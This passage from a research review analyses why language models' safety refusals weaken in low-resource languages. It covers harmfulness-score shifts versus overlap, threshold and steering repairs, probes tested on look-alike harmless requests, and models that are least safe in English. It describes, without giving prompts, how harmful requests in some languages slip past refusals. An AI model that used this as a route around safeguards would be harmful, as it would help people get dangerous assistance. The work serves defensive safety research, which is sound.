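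The AUC was above 0.85 for most languages, and even the lowest AUCs for low-resource languages were far above 0.5. In several cases, a model refused few harmful requests in a language despite having a high AUC for it. Harmful requests in low-resource languages had lower average scores in all three models. A shift would produce this pattern, because the information would be present but the scores would be too low to trigger a refusal.

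An AUC of 0.85 still leaves a lot of overlap between harmful and harmless requests. If their scores followed two equally wide bell curves, the means would be about 1.5 standard deviations apart, and the best threshold would catch 77% of harmful requests and block 23% of harmless ones. The paper describes the downward movement mainly for harmful requests. If harmless requests moved down less, the gap between the two groups narrowed, and part of the change was increased overlap. Aziz and colleagues conclude that a complete absence of information about harmfulness can't explain many of the failures, which is a narrower claim than their title makes.

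They also tested adding multiples of $v$ to the hidden states. This restored many refusals in Qwen2.5 7B, and low-resource languages needed a larger multiple than high-resource ones. Lower scores in low-resource languages would explain the difference, but either cause can produce lower scores. In the toy example, adding 2 to every score would raise refusals of harmful requests to 98% in both imaginary languages. Refusals of harmless requests would be 2% in the shifted language and 50% in the overlapping one, so a test of this kind has to include harmless requests to tell the two causes apart.

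### Resetting the threshold

The better test is whether a new threshold separates harmful from harmless requests more accurately. With thresholds from high-resource languages, the scores often classified low-resource requests poorly, especially in Qwen and Llama. Setting the threshold with one or two harmful and harmless examples in the target language often improved classification. Computing a new direction from the same examples usually worked less well, which makes sense because it requires estimating thousands of entries instead of a single number.

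Aziz and colleagues used this to design a fix. They replaced the single direction with ten directions from high-resource languages and trained a logistic classifier on them. When the classifier labels a request as harmful, the method adds $v$ to the hidden state; otherwise it removes $v$. The table shows the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones, in percentage points, averaged over six low-resource languages.

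| Model | No repair | High-resource examples only | With 32 target-language examples of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

With the target-language examples, average refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from about 10% to 12.7%. Accuracy on a general knowledge test hardly changed. A correctable shift therefore accounts for a good part of the gap, but the refusal rate for harmful requests is still well below the 87.9% in high-resource languages.

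The remaining failures have different causes in Gemma and Qwen. In Gemma, the classifier had labelled 94% of the remaining unrefused requests as harmless. In Qwen, it had correctly labelled 68% of them as harmful, but the model answered even after the method added $v$. For Amharic in Qwen, the classifier flagged 84% of harmful requests, but the model still answered many of these, amounting to more than half of all harmful requests. The size of the addition was based on scores from high-resource languages and may have been too small for Amharic. Refusal may also depend on something besides the harmfulness score. Zhao and colleagues (2025), whose work Wang and colleagues discuss, found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately.

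Refusal rates for individual languages also depend on which model judges the answers. Llama 3.1's refusal rate for harmful Japanese requests was 57% with GPT-4o-mini, the judge in this study, and 95% with PolyGuard, a safety classifier. PolyGuard doesn't cover the six low-resource languages. Another classifier, Qwen3Guard, covers four of them, and the average refusal rates it measured for harmful requests in those four were within 4 percentage points of GPT-4o-mini's. So the gap between resource tiers is more reliable than the ranking of individual languages.

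### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

A high AUC may reflect surface differences between the harmful and harmless requests instead of harmfulness. Aziz and colleagues took the harmless requests from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones from safety tests, so the two sets differ in more than the harm they could cause.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested this with a logistic probe that they trained on English requests and applied to nine other languages. In one test, the harmless requests were Alpaca instructions. In the other, they came from XSTest, a set of harmless requests worded like harmful ones. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program would be an example. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.69 with the Alpaca instructions and 0.53 with the XSTest ones. The probe's results for Qwen2.5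 7B include:

| Language | AUC, everyday harmless requests | AUC, similar-looking harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The pattern was similar in Aya Expanse 8B. Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harmfulness itself degrades in low-resource languages, and that Aziz and colleagues missed this because their harmless requests were too easy to tell apart from the harmful ones. On this account, resetting the threshold helps because a weak signal of harmfulness remains.

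Poor translation does not seem to be the whole cause. Balani and Panda translated the requests back into English and compared them with the originals. The match was almost equally close for Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese, but the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Tokenisation may contribute, since Telugu needed about eight tokens per English word. After they controlled for both translation quality and token counts, the relation between resource tier and the fall in AUC was no longer statistically significant, though nine languages are too few for a firm conclusion.

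The design leaves another explanation open. Balani and Panda trained the probe on all 450 English requests, then tested it on translations of the same requests. With 450 examples in 3,584 dimensions, a probe can fit almost any labelling. It may have learned features of individual requests, which would carry over to French if each French sentence lies near its English original. In Amharic, where translations match less closely, the AUC would fall even if the model represented harmfulness well. Cross-validation rules out pure memorisation in English, but they did not hold out requests for the other languages. Testing the probe only on translations of unseen requests would solve the problem.

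The two tests also used different layers, 13 for the everyday requests and 23 for the similar-looking ones, because each layer gave the best English result for its test. The change of layer may therefore account for some of the fall in AUC. The paper also describes XSTest inconsistently, calling the 200 requests labelled harmful "safe requests" in one passage.

Even so, the objection to easy comparisons is sound, and it applies to English as well. Balani and Panda cite Schwarz (2026), who matched harmful and harmless requests by topic and wording but did not compare languages. With matched requests, the AUC of a difference-of-means probe, the kind Aziz and colleagues use, fell from at least 0.996 to between 0.59 and 0.69. Nobody has yet repeated the threshold repair in low-resource languages with harmless requests matched this way. Doing so would show how much of the repair's success depends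 on surface features.

### Repairs that bring languages closer together

Several training methods reduce unsafe answers by making representations more alike across languages. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to safety training that makes the vectors for the same prompt in different languages point in the same direction. *LASA* (2026) applies safety training in the part of the model where representations depend more on meaning than on language. It reports that the average rate of successful attacks fell from 24.7% to 2.8% on Llama 3.1 8B, and that the rate after training was 3% to 4% on Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

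*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) edits a model's weights without retraining. It looks for a transformation that moves harmful requests in low-resource languages to where harmful requests lie in high-resource ones, while leaving harmless requests alone. If $\Delta W$ is the change to a weight matrix and $h$ is the hidden state of a harmless request, the edit has to satisfy

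$$\Delta W\,h \approx 0$$

The edit can then be limited to directions that harmless requests hardly use. The method works only if harmful and harmless requests are already partly separate. If they overlapped completely, no such edit could change one group without changing the other.

These repairs suggest that shared representations are useful for safety, but they do not show that distance from English caused the unsafe answers. Both Bu and colleagues and *LASA* change the geometry and also train the model on how to respond to harmful requests, so either part could produce the improvement. A useful control would be to align the languages using only harmless parallel text and check whether the model refuses more harmful requests.

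### Models that fail more often in English

Distance from English cannot explain why some models are least safe in English. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 model configurations on 315 harmful requests in ten languages, with ten answers per request. English was the least safe language for 22 configurations (all 16 from Grok, all 4 from DeepSeek and 2 of the 5 from Claude). Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

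A configuration is a model at one of several sampling settings, so the 22 cases come from far fewer models. The DeepSeek configurations gave unsafe answers only about 3% of the time overall, so their differences are also small in absolute terms. For Grok, Zhang and colleagues checked whether answers in other languages were safe because the model had failed to understand the request. This happened in only 2.2% of cases, too few to explain the difference. On a second set of requests, a similar number of configurations, 22 of 53, were least safe in English, though fewer of these were Grok models and more were GPT models.

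To separate the possible causes, they modelled the probability that model $j$ responds safely to request $i$ in language $L$ as

$$\sigma\bigl(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j+\delta_{jL})-(\beta_i+\gamma_L+\tau_{iL})]\bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. The model's general safety is $\theta_j$, and $\delta_{jL}$ is its adjustment for the language. The difficulty of the request is $\beta_i$, the general difficulty of the language is $\gamma_L$, and $\tau_{iL}$ is the extra difficulty of that request in that language. The factor $\alpha_i$ sets how sharply the request distinguishes safer models from less safe ones.

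The three terms that depend on language are zero for English, so in the model, unsafe English answers depend only on general safety and the difficulty of the request. Grok configurations that answer without a reasoning step had the lowest general safety, and their language adjustments were mostly positive. Translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in $\tau_{iL}$, although a few serious mistranslations produced some of the most extreme values.

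Answers in low-resource languages also varied more between repeated attempts at the same request. This would be expected if many requests lie near the threshold for refusal, whether because of a shift or an overlap. All 61 configurations come from closed models, so Zhang and colleagues could not examine the hidden states to tell a shift from an overlap.
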